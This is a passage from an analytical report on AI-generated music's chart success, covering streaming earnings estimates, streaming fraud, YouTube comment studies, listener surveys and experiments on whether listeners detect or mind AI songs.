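Schomer suggests that the AI acts' streams first jumped because of upgrades to Suno, which made the songs longer and better, and because streaming services placed the songs in automatically generated playlists and recommendations. A playlist can bring a song plays from people who never chose it and may not know who is singing, and those plays can disappear as soon as the playlist changes. Stream totals alone don't distinguish these plays from those of people who searched for Breaking Rust by name.

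Jennie Hayes Kurtz, a singer in the country band Brother and The Hayes, told AFP that many "passive" listeners don't care whether AI made a song, while those who go to concerts and buy merchandise care a great deal. Luminate likewise describes country listeners as "lean-back", meaning they play a lot of music but do less to follow and promote artists. This could make it easy for an anonymous country act to collect streams.

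The difference between genres is small, though. Luminate classes 22% of country listeners as superfans, people who engage with artists in at least five ways, such as going to concerts or buying merchandise. The figure is 26% for pop, 34% for K-pop and 20% for all music listeners. By this measure, country fans are no more passive than the average listener.

### How Kapwing turned plays into dollars

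In July 2026, news sites reported that ten AI acts had earned $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube. The estimate comes from Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*. Kapwing sells editing software, including AI tools, to online video creators, so it benefits from publicity about how much they can earn with AI. But it published its method, so anyone can redo the calculation.

Kapwing took the names of popular acts from AiMCharts, a database of AI music, and looked up their total plays on Songstats, a service that tracks artists' statistics. It estimated earnings by assuming that every Spotify stream earned $0.004 and every 1,000 YouTube views earned $2.12. The totals cover each act's whole career.

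Breaking Rust had 79.4 million Spotify streams, worth about $318,000 at roughly $0.004 per stream, and 71.7 million YouTube views, worth about $152,000, for a total of about $470,000. The same calculation gives Cain Walker about $262,000 from 41.3 million streams and 45.5 million views. PopCrush's *AI Country Artists Are Making Hundreds of Thousands of Dollars* puts their combined estimated earnings at $731,851.

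The $6.1 million in Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* combines the earnings of the top ten acts on Spotify ($2.38 million) and the top ten on YouTube ($3.7 million). The two lists are not identical, so the total covers more than ten acts. The $732,000 may not all be part of that total, because it includes both country acts' earnings on both platforms, whether or not they made each top ten.

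No company pays a fixed $0.004. Spotify divides its royalty money according to each recording's share of all streams, as Bandwagon's *This site exposes how AI artists are cashing in on Spotify* explains, so the value of one stream varies. Digital Journal describes an earlier estimate of AI acts' earnings, by the ticket site SeatPick, that used a range of $0.003 to $0.0084. Applying that range to Kapwing's Spotify figures, and leaving its YouTube rate alone, changes the totals considerably:

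| Assumed payment per Spotify stream | The two top tens | Breaking Rust and Cain Walker |
|---|---|---|
| $0.003 | $5.5 million | $611,000 |
| $0.004 (Kapwing's rate) | $6.1 million | $732,000 |
| $0.0084 | $8.7 million | $1.26 million |

The YouTube rate matters even more for the larger total, because YouTube accounts for three-fifths of it. If 1,000 views earned half as much, the $6.1 million would fall to about $4.2 million. Kapwing used the midpoint of a wide range published by the statistics site Social Blade, but actual payments depend on advertising, which differs by country and type of video.

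Another site, SlopTracker, estimated that Breaking Rust's ten biggest songs earned over $297,000 on Spotify, close to Kapwing's estimate of $318,000. Both figures are outsiders' estimates and don't confirm what Spotify paid. A distributor may also have taken a share before the money reached the person behind the act.

A bigger problem is deciding who counts as an AI act. A third of the $6.1 million comes from one YouTube channel, Cherry 葵 Nightcore, which posts sped-up remixes. Its creator claims to make them with ordinary music software, and Kapwing can only guess that AI was used in the underlying songs. Without that channel, the total would be about $4.1 million. BOI WHAT, another top earner, is a human musician who writes and plays metalcore and uses AI to add SpongeBob characters' voices.

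Kapwing also made at least one mistake. It gives Cherry 葵 36.1 million subscribers, then says that the synth-rock act Masters of Prophecy, which also has 36.1 million followers, has nearly ten times as many as any other AI act. Masters of Prophecy's following may not be genuine. The researchers Ryan Broderick and Adam Bumas found that its channel went from fewer than 300 subscribers to more than 100,000 in a day without posting anything new.

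These figures are also worldwide, so they can't show what American listeners like. Enlly Blue, a blues persona, earned the most on Spotify, with 95.2 million streams. Luminate had counted only 5.7 million US streams for the act across all services by late February. Growth between February and July may explain some of the difference, but most of the audience is probably abroad.

Based on Kapwing's numbers, a few AI personas have probably earned their makers a living. The numbers are too rough to rank genres by income, and a career total doesn't show whether an act's audience is growing or shrinking.

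### AI uploads and streaming fraud

Most people who upload AI songs are unlikely to find even a modest audience. By October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on its busiest days. Wendel (2026) reports in a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that such tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple Music, said in April that AI had generated more than a third of the music the service receives each month, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *Top 5 AI Music News* (2026).

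The gap between uploads and streams does not by itself show that AI songs do worse than human ones, because new songs compete with decades of older music and most human songs fail too. Nearly half of the 253 million tracks that Luminate monitored in 2025 had ten plays or fewer that year. A fairer comparison would be between AI and human songs uploaded in the same month by people with no following.

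Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters usually have automated accounts play songs repeatedly to collect royalties. Royalties come from a shared pool, so each fake stream slightly reduces what other musicians earn. At $0.004 a stream, ten million plays earn $40,000. That many plays would look suspicious for one unknown song, but might not if they were spread across 10,000 songs with a thousand plays each. Music generators have made it cheap to produce that many songs.

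If 85% of streams of fully AI-generated songs are still fraudulent, real people's streams of them make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. This estimate is rough because it combines a maximum for 2025 with a share for 2026. Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, so they may do better on services that recommend them. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, which gives it a reason to emphasize the problem.

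The 85% figure is a share of plays, not of uploaders, so it doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI songs. A few people with large networks of automated accounts could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

Deezer's fraud figure is also poor evidence against the acts on the charts. Someone stealing royalties wants to spread fake plays across many songs to avoid notice, while someone faking a hit has to concentrate them on one. Deezer doesn't publish fraud rates for individual acts or genres, so its figures can't show whether Breaking Rust's streams are more or less genuine than those of a little-known AI act. Kapwing's estimates assume that every stream earned money. Deezer withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fake, and if Spotify did the same for any of these acts, they earned less than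 Kapwing estimates.

Ordinary listeners save AI songs, perhaps often without realizing it. Deezer checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found that nearly 57% of them had at least one fully AI-generated track (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Someone with hundreds of saved songs could easily have one such track, but the finding still suggests that AI music has reached a lot of people while taking up little of their listening time.

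### Gospel submissions to a chart for AI songs

The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) publishes a weekly chart only for music made with AI. In September, SIQA (2026) reported that gospel had nearly doubled its share of submitted songs and overtaken R&B in the chart's top ten, though R&B and soul still had the most submissions. The report covers 1,743 submissions from 886 artists between 1 April and 20 August.

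Gospel's share could have nearly doubled without any rise in the number of gospel songs, because total weekly submissions fell by about half. SIQA's first-quarter data covered 1,551 tracks, and the chart, which began on 30 January, ran for nine full weeks that quarter, according to The AI Musicpreneur. That is about 170 submissions a week, compared with 87 a week from April to August. This calculation is rough because the early weeks may have included a backlog of older songs, but the doubling could be largely a result of people submitting fewer songs in other genres.

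Either way, submissions show what makers produce and choose to enter, not what the public wants to hear, since a song nobody plays counts as much as a hit. With only 886 artists taking part, a few dozen gospel makers who heard about the chart from one another could noticeably shift the shares.

*AI music now has its own “Billboard charts”* (Wieduwilt, 2026) explains that makers must be open about how they created a song and may not clone a real public figure's voice. These rules may draw a larger share of gospel makers than of country makers to the chart. The openness rule gives someone running an anonymous country persona good reason to stay away, but it wouldn't deter a gospel writer who is proud of her lyrics and happy to say that AI sings them.

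Gospel's rise in the top ten is a little closer to evidence of demand, but the chart ranks AI songs only against other AI songs whose makers entered them. It can't show whether gospel listeners prefer AI songs to human recordings, or accept them more readily than R&B listeners do. A song's rank may also depend more on a record company's support than on genre, since one Warner Music artist held first place for fourteen weeks in a row.

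## What people say about AI music on YouTube

A September 2026 report linked the AI songs on the Christian, gospel and country charts to discussions on YouTube, where people seemed to find AI more acceptable in some genres than in others. If the report is right, these genres' listeners are unusually tolerant of AI, and their tolerance helps explain the hits. The first claim could be true without the second, since commenters could be friendlier to AI gospel than to AI pop without affecting any chart.

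For country, the claim contradicts what people close to the music expected. Josh Antonuccio told Semancik that most people would think electronic and ambient music are easier for AI, while country feels "much more sacred" to the history of American music. Aaron Ryan, an editor at the country music site Whiskey Riff, saw more backlash against AI from artists and fans in country than in other genres, according to Straight Arrow News' *An AI-generated country song is a smash hit*. Ryan was also giving an impression, probably based on people who follow country closely, and the people who comment under an AI country song may be a different group.

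### How a comment study works

Researchers usually search YouTube for a phrase and keep the videos with the most views and comments. Vural and Çetin (2025) chose seven videos with 443,000 to 3.2 million views for *Popüler Müzik Eserlerinin Yapay Zekâ Tarafından Yeniden Yorumlanması*, a Turkish study of AI versions of popular songs. This method favors songs that people enjoyed, because bad AI songs rarely get that many views. In *AI Covers*, Ünal and Taylan acknowledge the same bias in their choice of five popular Turkish videos.

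A program then downloads the comments, along with details such as when they were posted and how many likes they received. Next, the researchers remove links, spam and repeated comments. Removing repeated comments could distort a study of gospel. If 500 people write "Amen" and another 500 write differently worded complaints, a program that keeps one copy of each distinct comment would keep one "Amen" and all 500 complaints.

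To score the mood of the comments, Vural and Çetin used VADER, a program designed for social media posts. So did Fong and Lam, in *Exploring Audience Perceptions and Cultural Influences*, a study of the virtual singer Noonoouri. VADER has a dictionary that rates words from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). It adjusts the ratings for such things as capital letters, exclamation marks and the word "not", adds them up to get a total, *s*, and converts that into a score between −1 and 1:

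score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

Comments that score 0.05 or more count as positive, those at −0.05 or below as negative, and the rest as neutral. Word ratings that add up to 0.2 are enough for a positive score, so one mildly pleasant word can make a whole comment count as positive.

The score also measures the mood of a comment's words, not the commenter's opinion of AI. The comment "I love real singers" counts as positive when posted under an AI song. A woman's comment that a hymn made her cry because her mother had died may count as negative, even if she plays the hymn every day.

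Cleaning the comments can add more errors. Both teams removed "stop words", very common words such as "the" and "of", and the standard lists include "not". If the researchers used such a list unchanged, "not good" became "good". Sarcasm is hard even for human readers to recognize. Fong and Lam list as favorable a comment that says the song "goes hard" when "ON MUTE", a joke about how bad it sounds.

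To find out what people are talking about, researchers read the comments, label them with codes and group the codes into themes. Ünal and Taylan tested their codes by having both of them label the same 403 comments, a tenth of the total, with the second researcher unable to see the first one's choices. They then calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

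kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two researchers' kappa was 0.82, which is high. If chance alone would have made them agree on 40% of the comments, for example, that kappa means they agreed on 89%. They read the comments in much the same way, but the commenters may still not have been typical listeners.

### Reactions to covers and a virtual singer

Vural and Çetin classed 46% of 9,593 comments on seven YouTube videos as positive, 41% as neutral and 13% as negative. The videos are all covers made by voice cloning, in which someone trains a model on recordings of a voice and uses it to replace the original singer in an existing song. A music generator like Suno produces a new song instead.

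| Cloned voice and song | Comments | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lana Del Rey, "Skyfall" | 710 | 53.4% | 39.0% | 7.6% |
| Kanye West and Playboi Carti, "Somebody That I Used to Know" | 2,476 | 42.3% | 42.9% | 14.8% |
| Squidward (*SpongeBob SquarePants*), "My Way" | 3,903 | 45.6% | 41.7% | 12.7% |
| Freddie Mercury, "Set Fire to the Rain" | 635 | 47.7% | 41.4% | 10.9% |
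| Eric Cartman (*South Park*), "Bring Me to Life" | 461 | 59.5% | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| Dr. Doofenshmirtz (*Phineas and Ferb*), "How Bad Can I Be" | 1,122 | 41.5% | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| SpongeBob, "Take On Me" | 286 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 6.6% |

The videos with the highest and lowest shares of positive comments both feature cartoon characters, Cartman and Doofenshmirtz. Since two comic covers can differ by 18 percentage points, a similar gap between one gospel video and one pop video would be little evidence of a difference between the genres. A study of genres needs many videos from each. The overall positive share of 46% mostly reflects the Kanye West and Squidward videos, which account for two-thirds of the comments.

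Many commenters were curious about the technology. They asked which voice model the maker had used, whether the cover was legal and which character would sing next. Vural and Çetin rank curiosity as the most common theme, but their theme counts contain mistakes. They report 94 comments about nostalgia in total, yet 188 under the Doofenshmirtz video alone.

Noonoouri, a computer-animated character with a partly synthetic voice, got a much colder reception. The German designer Joerg Zuber created the character, and Warner Music signed it in 2023. Fong and Lam studied 711 comments on 12 music videos posted between August 2023 and October 2024. They classed 504 (70.9%) as negative, 188 (26.4%) as positive and 19 as surprised or confused. Another passage in their paper gives 72.7% negative and 25.2% positive.

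Among comments that were either positive or negative, 78% were favorable in the Turkish study and 27% in the Noonoouri study. The two teams sorted comments differently, so the exact gap means little. Because both studies are about mainstream popular music, genre can't explain most of the difference between them.

Comments by Noonoouri's critics suggest better explanations. The critics called the voice "scratchy" and "grainy", complained about the animation and compared the character unfavorably with Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer with a large following. Fong and Lam counted 96 comments about AI replacing human performers, 83 about technical quality and 45 about a lack of originality. Another 36 raised ethical objections, often that the character looked like a sexualized child.

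A gospel persona with a smoother voice and a dignified face would avoid many of these complaints, and so would a pop persona. Some of the smaller counts may also be unreliable, because the paper's description of technical quality includes praise for the AI's "technically accurate explanations", which makes no sense for a singer.

Nostalgia was another reason for approval among commenters on the Turkish covers that Ünal and Taylan studied. Four of the five videos use the voice of the late rock singer Cem Karaca, two of them in invented duets with Barış Manço, who is also dead. Supporters wrote about goosebumps, their childhoods and the pleasure of hearing Manço again. Critics found the voices soulless or objected that the dead singers had not consented, and some people had mixed feelings about the same song. Only 128 of the 4,029 comments, about 3%, were about copyright.

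The affection in these comments was for human singers whom people already loved. The AI personas on the gospel and country charts have no such history with listeners, but their songs can still stir memories. Some commenters on Ünal and Taylan's videos wrote about their own lives, including one who said a song brought back memories of a father. AI songs with titles like "Tell Me, How Is Heaven?" seem likely to attract many such comments, which can be warm and sincere without expressing any view about AI.

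None of these three studies includes a gospel or country song. They show that comments on AI music can be enthusiastic or scathing even within popular music, so testing the claim about genres requires comparing genres directly.

### Sincere and mocking uses of "We Are Charlie Kirk"

Religious AI music adds another difficulty, because devout praise and mockery can look the same. Musicology Now's *"We Are Charlie Kirk" and the Gospel According to AI* examines the AI-generated tribute that spread after the activist Charlie Kirk's death. The song is a power ballad in the style of 1980s white gospel, and its chorus promises to carry Kirk's flame and fight for the gospel. It had more than 1.8 million saves on Spotify when the essay appeared.

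Some of those listeners were mourning Kirk, but many others were joking. People set ironic videos to the song on TikTok, then on Instagram and X, and DJs remixed it into styles such as Brazilian funk. The essay calls the result "devotional parody". The song closely follows a style that decades of evangelical performance have made familiar, which is why it both moves Kirk's admirers and amuses his opponents. One human songwriter complained that the AI parodies had overshadowed a heartfelt tribute.

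People have long made fun of gospel songs. In the early twentieth century, members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical labor union, turned "In the Sweet By and By" into a song promising "pie in the sky when you die". According to Musicology Now, a song can now pass more quickly from worshippers to people who laugh at it. The lack of a recognizable author may speed this up, since people feel freer to reuse a song that nobody seems to own.

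On YouTube, some viewers compared "We Are Charlie Kirk" to Walmart, *South Park* and Eurovision. Researchers can't use a sentiment dictionary such as VADER's to determine whether someone who calls the song a masterpiece means it. Many creators also turned off comments to limit trolling, so anyone who collects the remaining comments will miss the videos whose creators expected the most mockery.

There is better evidence that some conservative Christians accept AI. The YouTube channel ViVO Tunes openly advertises "AI-generated songs and videos that glorify God", streams "Christian AI Concerts" and made a video in which an artificial J.D. Vance sings the Kirk song. Pastor Jack Graham showed an AI-generated video of Kirk during a sermon at Prestonwood Baptist Church in Texas.

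These examples come from white evangelical culture, though, so they are weak evidence about listeners to the mostly Black tradition that Billboard's gospel charts cover. People who admired Kirk may also have welcomed almost any tribute, AI-generated or not.

### How a minority can write most of the comments

Very few viewers leave a comment. The five videos Ünal and Taylan studied had about 8.5 million views and 4,141 comments before cleaning, or one comment for every 2,050 views. Noonoouri's channel had one for every 490. The comments represent viewers well only if people with different opinions are equally likely to comment.

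Suppose 100,000 people hear an AI gospel song. 10% of them are happy for AI to make such music, and the rest are unhappy or indifferent. If one in 100 of the 10,000 who are happy leaves a comment, they leave 100 comments. If one in 1,000 of the other 90,000 does, they leave 90. The people who accept AI would then write 53% of the comments, although they are only 10% of the audience.

If *p* is the share of listeners who accept AI, and they are *r* times as likely as the others to comment, their share of the comments is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). The table shows how quickly their share of the comments diverges from their real share of listeners as *r* moves away from 1.

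| Listeners who accept AI | Their share of comments if equally likely to write | If 3 times as likely | If 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The effect in the top row could make genres appear to differ when they don't. Imagine that 10% of gospel listeners and 10% of pop listeners accept AI. If the accepting gospel listeners are ten times as likely as other gospel listeners to comment, while all pop listeners are equally likely to, a researcher counting comments would find 53% acceptance in gospel and 10% in pop. Something like this could happen if gospel listeners are used to responding aloud in church and write "Amen" or a short prayer under songs they like. A researcher could check whether they do this more than pop fans by comparing comments on videos by human singers.

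Differences in who chooses to comment can also exaggerate hostility. If people who disliked the Noonoouri videos were 2.7 times as likely to comment as those who liked them, an evenly split audience would have produced the results Fong and Lam found.

The people who comment on AI songs on YouTube are a select group. YouTube recommends videos partly based on what people have watched, so someone who avoids AI music will see less of it. Comments under an AI song can therefore be friendly even while the wider public is losing interest, which seems to be happening, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Comments under a news report about AI music would come from a different audience and might well be much angrier.

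### Deleted comments, bots and listeners who don't know

Channel owners can delete comments, hold them for approval and block particular words, so a researcher who arrives months later sees only what is left. If a song receives 600 favorable comments and 400 hostile ones, and the owner deletes half the hostile ones, the favorable share rises from 60% to 75%. Someone trying to pass off an AI persona as human has an obvious reason to remove comments identifying it as AI.

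Channel owners don't always delete insulting comments. All the Noonoouri comments came from the character's official channel, where hundreds of insults were still visible. Researchers' own deletions can also affect the results, but they can't have had much effect in the Turkish covers study. Ünal and Taylan removed 112 comments, including duplicates, insults and advertising, less than 3% of the total.

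Bots are harder to assess. A promoter can use automated accounts to post praise, just as fraudsters use them to play songs. Removing duplicates catches a bot that posts the same sentence 200 times, but not one that uses a language model to write 200 different sentences. To find the second kind, researchers would have to look for signs such as new accounts, bursts of comments within a few minutes, and the same accounts praising the same unknown singers. The cleaning steps in the three studies weren't designed to do this, so bots could have written many of the comments, though this gap isn't evidence that they did.

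Many people who praise an AI song may think a human is singing, which is the most serious problem for the claim about genres. Listeners were unlikely to make this mistake with the Turkish covers, most of which had titles saying they were AI, or with SpongeBob singing a-ha, but it is much more likely with a realistic persona. DW reports that in a study by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of people could not tell AI tracks from human ones. Billboard's Kristin Robinson said in Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* that she noticed an early viral AI song on TikTok only because it "sounded kind of weird".

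Michigan Public describes Xania Monet and Breaking Rust as "self-disclosed" AI projects. But not everyone who hears a song on autoplay sees a notice on the artist's profile. Musicology Now mentions fake Kirk tributes in the voices of Adele, Eminem and Taylor Swift that collected millions of views on YouTube. Some viewers presumably believed the stars had recorded them.

Solomon Ray is the clearest gospel example. According to Roll to Disbelieve's *Solomon Ray has no soul but then neither does his industry*, a blog post critical of the Christian music business, the top comments on "Find Your Rest" were full of fire emojis. The official channel posted the song's lyric video on 7 November 2025, and the Christian singer Forrest Frank drew attention to the act's AI origins on 19 November. People who praised the song in those twelve days clearly liked it, but many may not have known it was made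 with AI, so their praise doesn't necessarily mean they accept AI music.

Counting only the comments that mention AI would exclude people who don't know the singer is AI-generated, but it would also exclude those who know and don't care, who may be the most accepting of all. People who bring up AI are likely to have strong opinions about it. Comparing comments from before and after a singer is exposed as AI-generated could give researchers a better answer, especially if the same people kept returning to the video.

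### From comments to chart places

Even if a careful study found that YouTube commenters accept AI more readily in gospel and country, this would explain the songs' chart positions only if the commenters resembled the genre's wider audience and their approval led people to do something that a chart counts. Playing the video on YouTube has not counted since January 2026. Because these are weekly US charts, enough people would also have to act in the United States within the same week.

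Turning views into sales seems difficult. According to GOOD's *If a song moves you does it matter who made it*, the AI rock act Enlly Blue had a video with more than 10 million views and entered the rock sales chart at No. 15 with 1,000 downloads. Even if every buyer came from YouTube, that is one download per 10,000 views. The true rate could be higher, because some views may have come after the chart week.

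At the same rate, the roughly 2,500 downloads that put Breaking Rust at No. 1 in country would have required 25 million views. All of Breaking Rust's videos had a total of 71.7 million views by July 2026, eight months after the song topped the chart. Some of the buyers may well have come from YouTube, but probably not all of them in one week, unless country viewers are much more likely to buy.

Sales charts also don't require broad acceptance of AI. If 10 million Americans listen to country, 2,500 buyers are one listener in 4,000, so an AI song could top the country sales chart even if every other listener disliked AI music. Acceptance would matter more on a combined chart such as Hot Gospel Songs.

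Chart success could also affect the comments. A No. 1 leads to news stories, and people who read them go to YouTube to hear the song. Some of them like it and write that they don't care who made it. A researcher who collected the comments a month later would find plenty of acceptance, much of it from people who had heard of the song only because it was already a hit. The publicity would also bring critics, so it might make the comments friendlier or angrier.

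Solomon Ray's early success doesn't fit this pattern well. "Find Your Rest" was No. 1 on a Billboard gospel chart dated 29 November. If Billboard followed its usual calendar, that chart covered 14 to 20 November, and at most two of those days came after Frank's intervention. The argument over AI therefore can't explain most of that week's sales. An album released on 14 November and listeners' enthusiasm for the song may have helped.

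But that enthusiasm may not have started on YouTube, because many commenters there said they had discovered the song on TikTok. If some people went from TikTok to watch the video and others to buy the song, it would get friendly comments and a high chart position without either causing the other. The "We Are Charlie Kirk" jokes also became popular on TikTok before reaching other platforms.

The dates on comments can help separate these explanations. If approval on YouTube drives sales, views and comments from people who know the singer is AI should rise before downloads do, and for many songs. If chart news drives the comments, they should surge after the chart comes out. If TikTok drives both comments and sales, TikTok numbers should rise first. To support the claim about genres, approval from people who know the singer is AI would also have to be more common in gospel and country than in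 pop, rock and R&B, or the same amount of approval would have to go with more sales.

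## What surveys and listening experiments found

Surveys and listening experiments can come closer to the views of ordinary listeners than YouTube comments can, because commenters select themselves. A polling company chooses whom to ask, and an experimenter also controls what listeners know about a song. So far, hardly anyone has used either method to compare gospel, country and pop audiences.

### Interest fell in 2025 and then recovered

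Luminate asks Americans aged 13 and over who have heard of generative AI whether they would be more or less interested in listening to music if they knew that generative AI had produced it. Net interest, the share who are more interested minus the share who are less interested, fell from −13% in May 2025 (1,697 people) to −20% in November and December (1,752 people), according to Schomer. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) gives 44% less interested and 24% more interested in September, a net −20%, so most of the drop had happened by then.

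The seven-point fall could have come from just 3.5% of the public changing their minds, because each person who goes from "more interested" to "less interested" counts twice in a net figure. Net interest fell most among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, the youngest people surveyed, from −6% to −16%, though the oldest remained the most negative. The survey didn't collect reasons, but Schomer suggested to Michigan Public that musicians' campaigns against AI and young people's worries about jobs may have contributed.

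Listeners turned against AI music in 2025, but Luminate's next published figures, from July 2026, show a recovery. Interspace Music's *Luminate Study* reports that 38% of 1,758 people were less interested and 28% more interested, for a net figure of −10%. With samples of this size, two waves can differ by about five points by chance, so the rise from −20% is probably real, but −10% may be no different from the −13% of May 2025.

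The new figures also show a divide among young people, with net interest at +19% among 13- to 17-year-olds and −29% among 18- to 24-year-olds. People aged 25 to 44 were close to neutral at −3%, and those aged 55 and over were the most negative, according to Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026). The teenage group is probably small, since the late 2025 sample had only 475 people in Gen Z and Gen Alpha combined, but the 48-point gap between the two youngest groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

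How people feel also depends on which part of a song AI made. Schomer gives these answers from 1,420 music listeners in late 2025:

| What AI creates | Comfortable | Indifferent | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentals | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Lyrics | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| A new song's composition | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| The voice that sings a new song | 24% | 27% | 49% |

AI voices bother people more than AI lyrics do, and all the gospel and country personas have AI voices. Telisha Jones writes Xania Monet's lyrics, but that addresses only the smaller objection. Still, about half of listeners are comfortable with an AI voice or indifferent to it.

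### Surveys of genre, religion and region

Luminate's published figures compare age groups, not fans of different genres. The closest thing to a comparison by genre is a survey of more than 14,000 Americans aged 13 to 64 by MAX, a marketing company that pairs brands with musicians. Its *35% of Gen Zers Would Stop Liking a Song* reports that fans of salsa, banda and cumbia were the most interested in making music with AI, and fans of folk and indie the most resistant.

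MAX's explanation is that the creator's identity is central to folk and indie. If that is right, country and gospel fans should be resistant too, but the company's summary gives no figures for them. Wanting to make AI songs is also different from being happy to hear other people's. MAX says in its survey announcement that acceptance of AI-generated content "varies substantially by music genre" but doesn't say which fans accept it most.

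MAX also found that Black music fans were among the most interested in generating music with AI, and White fans among the most hostile. Gospel on the US charts comes mainly from Black churches, so a survey might find gospel fans friendlier to AI for reasons unrelated to gospel. Comparing Black gospel fans with Black R&B fans would help separate the effect of genre from that of race.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,119 US adults about their favorite genre and AI music. Half thought AI-generated music was generally worse than professionals' work, 3% thought it was better, and 37% weren't sure. Only 20% said they had ever listened to any, and another 20% didn't know whether they had. Respondents rated AI worst on meaning and emotion. Half thought it was worse than professionals at making meaningful music, compared with 34% for fun music.

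YouGov's published tables divide people by age, race, party, income and region, but not by favorite genre or religion. Region is a poor substitute, because people in the South listen to all kinds of music. YouGov could compare fans of different genres using the answers it already has, but the groups would be too small. Only 3% of respondents, about 33 people, named gospel or choir music as their favorite, so the margin of error for that group would be 17 points. For country, with about 120 people, it would be 9 points. A survey as large as MAX's might include 400 gospel fans, which would reduce their margin to about 5 points.

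University of Miami's *Leading the conversation on the future of music* (2025) describes a survey of 2,244 US adults that the university's music school commissioned with The Hollywood Reporter. The survey didn't ask directly about genres. *New National Poll on the Future of Music Shows Strong Opinions* reports that 52% weren't interested in listening to music created with AI even if their favorite artist made it, and 32% were.

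Malay Mail (2025) reports that roughly a third of respondents were open to AI avatars of pop, rap, country or rock artists. This is no evidence that people find AI more acceptable in country, but the article doesn't break the figure down by genre, and the poll surveyed the general public, not country fans. The article also reverses one of the poll's results, saying that just over half of Americans were willing to listen to AI music. It reports that 22% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats were comfortable with music that AI created without human help, a difference that could be due to chance.

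Apparently, then, nobody has tested on a representative sample whether gospel, Christian and country listeners accept AI more readily than other people do.

### What the 97% test asked

Deezer and Ipsos's finding that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music comes from a test of only three tracks. In October 2025 Ipsos played them to 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, including the United States. AI had generated two, and people had made the third. Participants had to say which, if any, were fully AI-generated. O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who misjudged even one track counted as failing.

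Random guessing would identify all three tracks correctly 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of participants did so, which being unable to hear a difference doesn't explain alone. One possible reason is that people tend to assume music is human. If participants called each track human 80% of the time, regardless of what it was, 3.2% would correctly identify two AI tracks and one human track (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

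The choice of tracks may also have misled people. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). A different old record might have produced a very different percentage, and three rock clips are weak evidence about gospel or country.

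*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could tell AI songs from human ones. The team paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection made in 2019, before Suno existed. Each participant heard four pairs and could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell. The team analyzed answers from 308 people who passed an attention check and didn't already know any of the songs.

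When participants picked one song from a randomly matched pair as the AI-generated one, they were right 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. An odd voice is probably easier to notice when the songs are similar, because there are fewer other differences to distract from it. These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which people didn't pick a single song. If those answers are counted as wrong, participants identified the AI song in about a third of all pairs.

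That result suggests that a country fan might more easily notice that Breaking Rust is AI-generated in a playlist of similar human singers than between a dance track and a rap. But the people in the experiment knew they were listening for AI, unlike most people who play music while driving.

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better on the test, as did those who already knew about AI music services, while older people did worse. A genre with an older audience could therefore have more listeners who don't notice AI, even if that audience dislikes AI music as much as anyone else. The test included no country or gospel songs, and its newest songs dated from February 2025. Suno has released several better versions since then, so a test with newer songs would probably be harder.

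### How a label experiment works

To find out whether people mind AI, researchers have to separate listeners' opinions of the sound from their opinions of its maker. Suppose 200 people hear the same recording. Half of them, chosen at random, read that a human singer made it, and the other half read that AI did. Everyone then rates the song from 1 to 5.

label effect = average rating with the AI label − average rating with the human label

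If the averages are 3.4 and 3.7, the label effect is −0.3. Both groups heard the same sound and were assigned their labels at random, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the label. Comparing a real AI song with a real human song wouldn't show this, because one of them might just be a better song. The method requires researchers to mislead some of the participants, at least until the experiment is over.

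### Pop songs in Singapore and imagined stories in America

Students in Singapore didn't rate songs lower when they had an AI label, although Suqi Chia and colleagues had expected them to. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how the team used Suno to make eight pop songs from the prompt "pop genre, happy and chill". Each of 64 students heard 30 seconds of every song. The team randomly credited four songs to human composers, with names such as Victoria Moore, and four to AI, with names such as TuneSoft.

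The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when they believed AI had made the song. The label made no clear difference to how vividly they pictured things, how absorbed they felt, or whether they wanted to hear the song again or buy it. The study had only 64 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect on any of these.

Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes got a less favorable result in two studies that asked 399 Americans whether they imagined a story while listening to instrumental music. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* explains that the first study used six human compositions, including pieces by Beethoven and Debussy, without naming the composers. The more strongly listeners believed that a computer had composed a piece, the less likely they were to imagine a story. That might only mean that when music doesn't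 move people, they are more likely to think a computer composed it.

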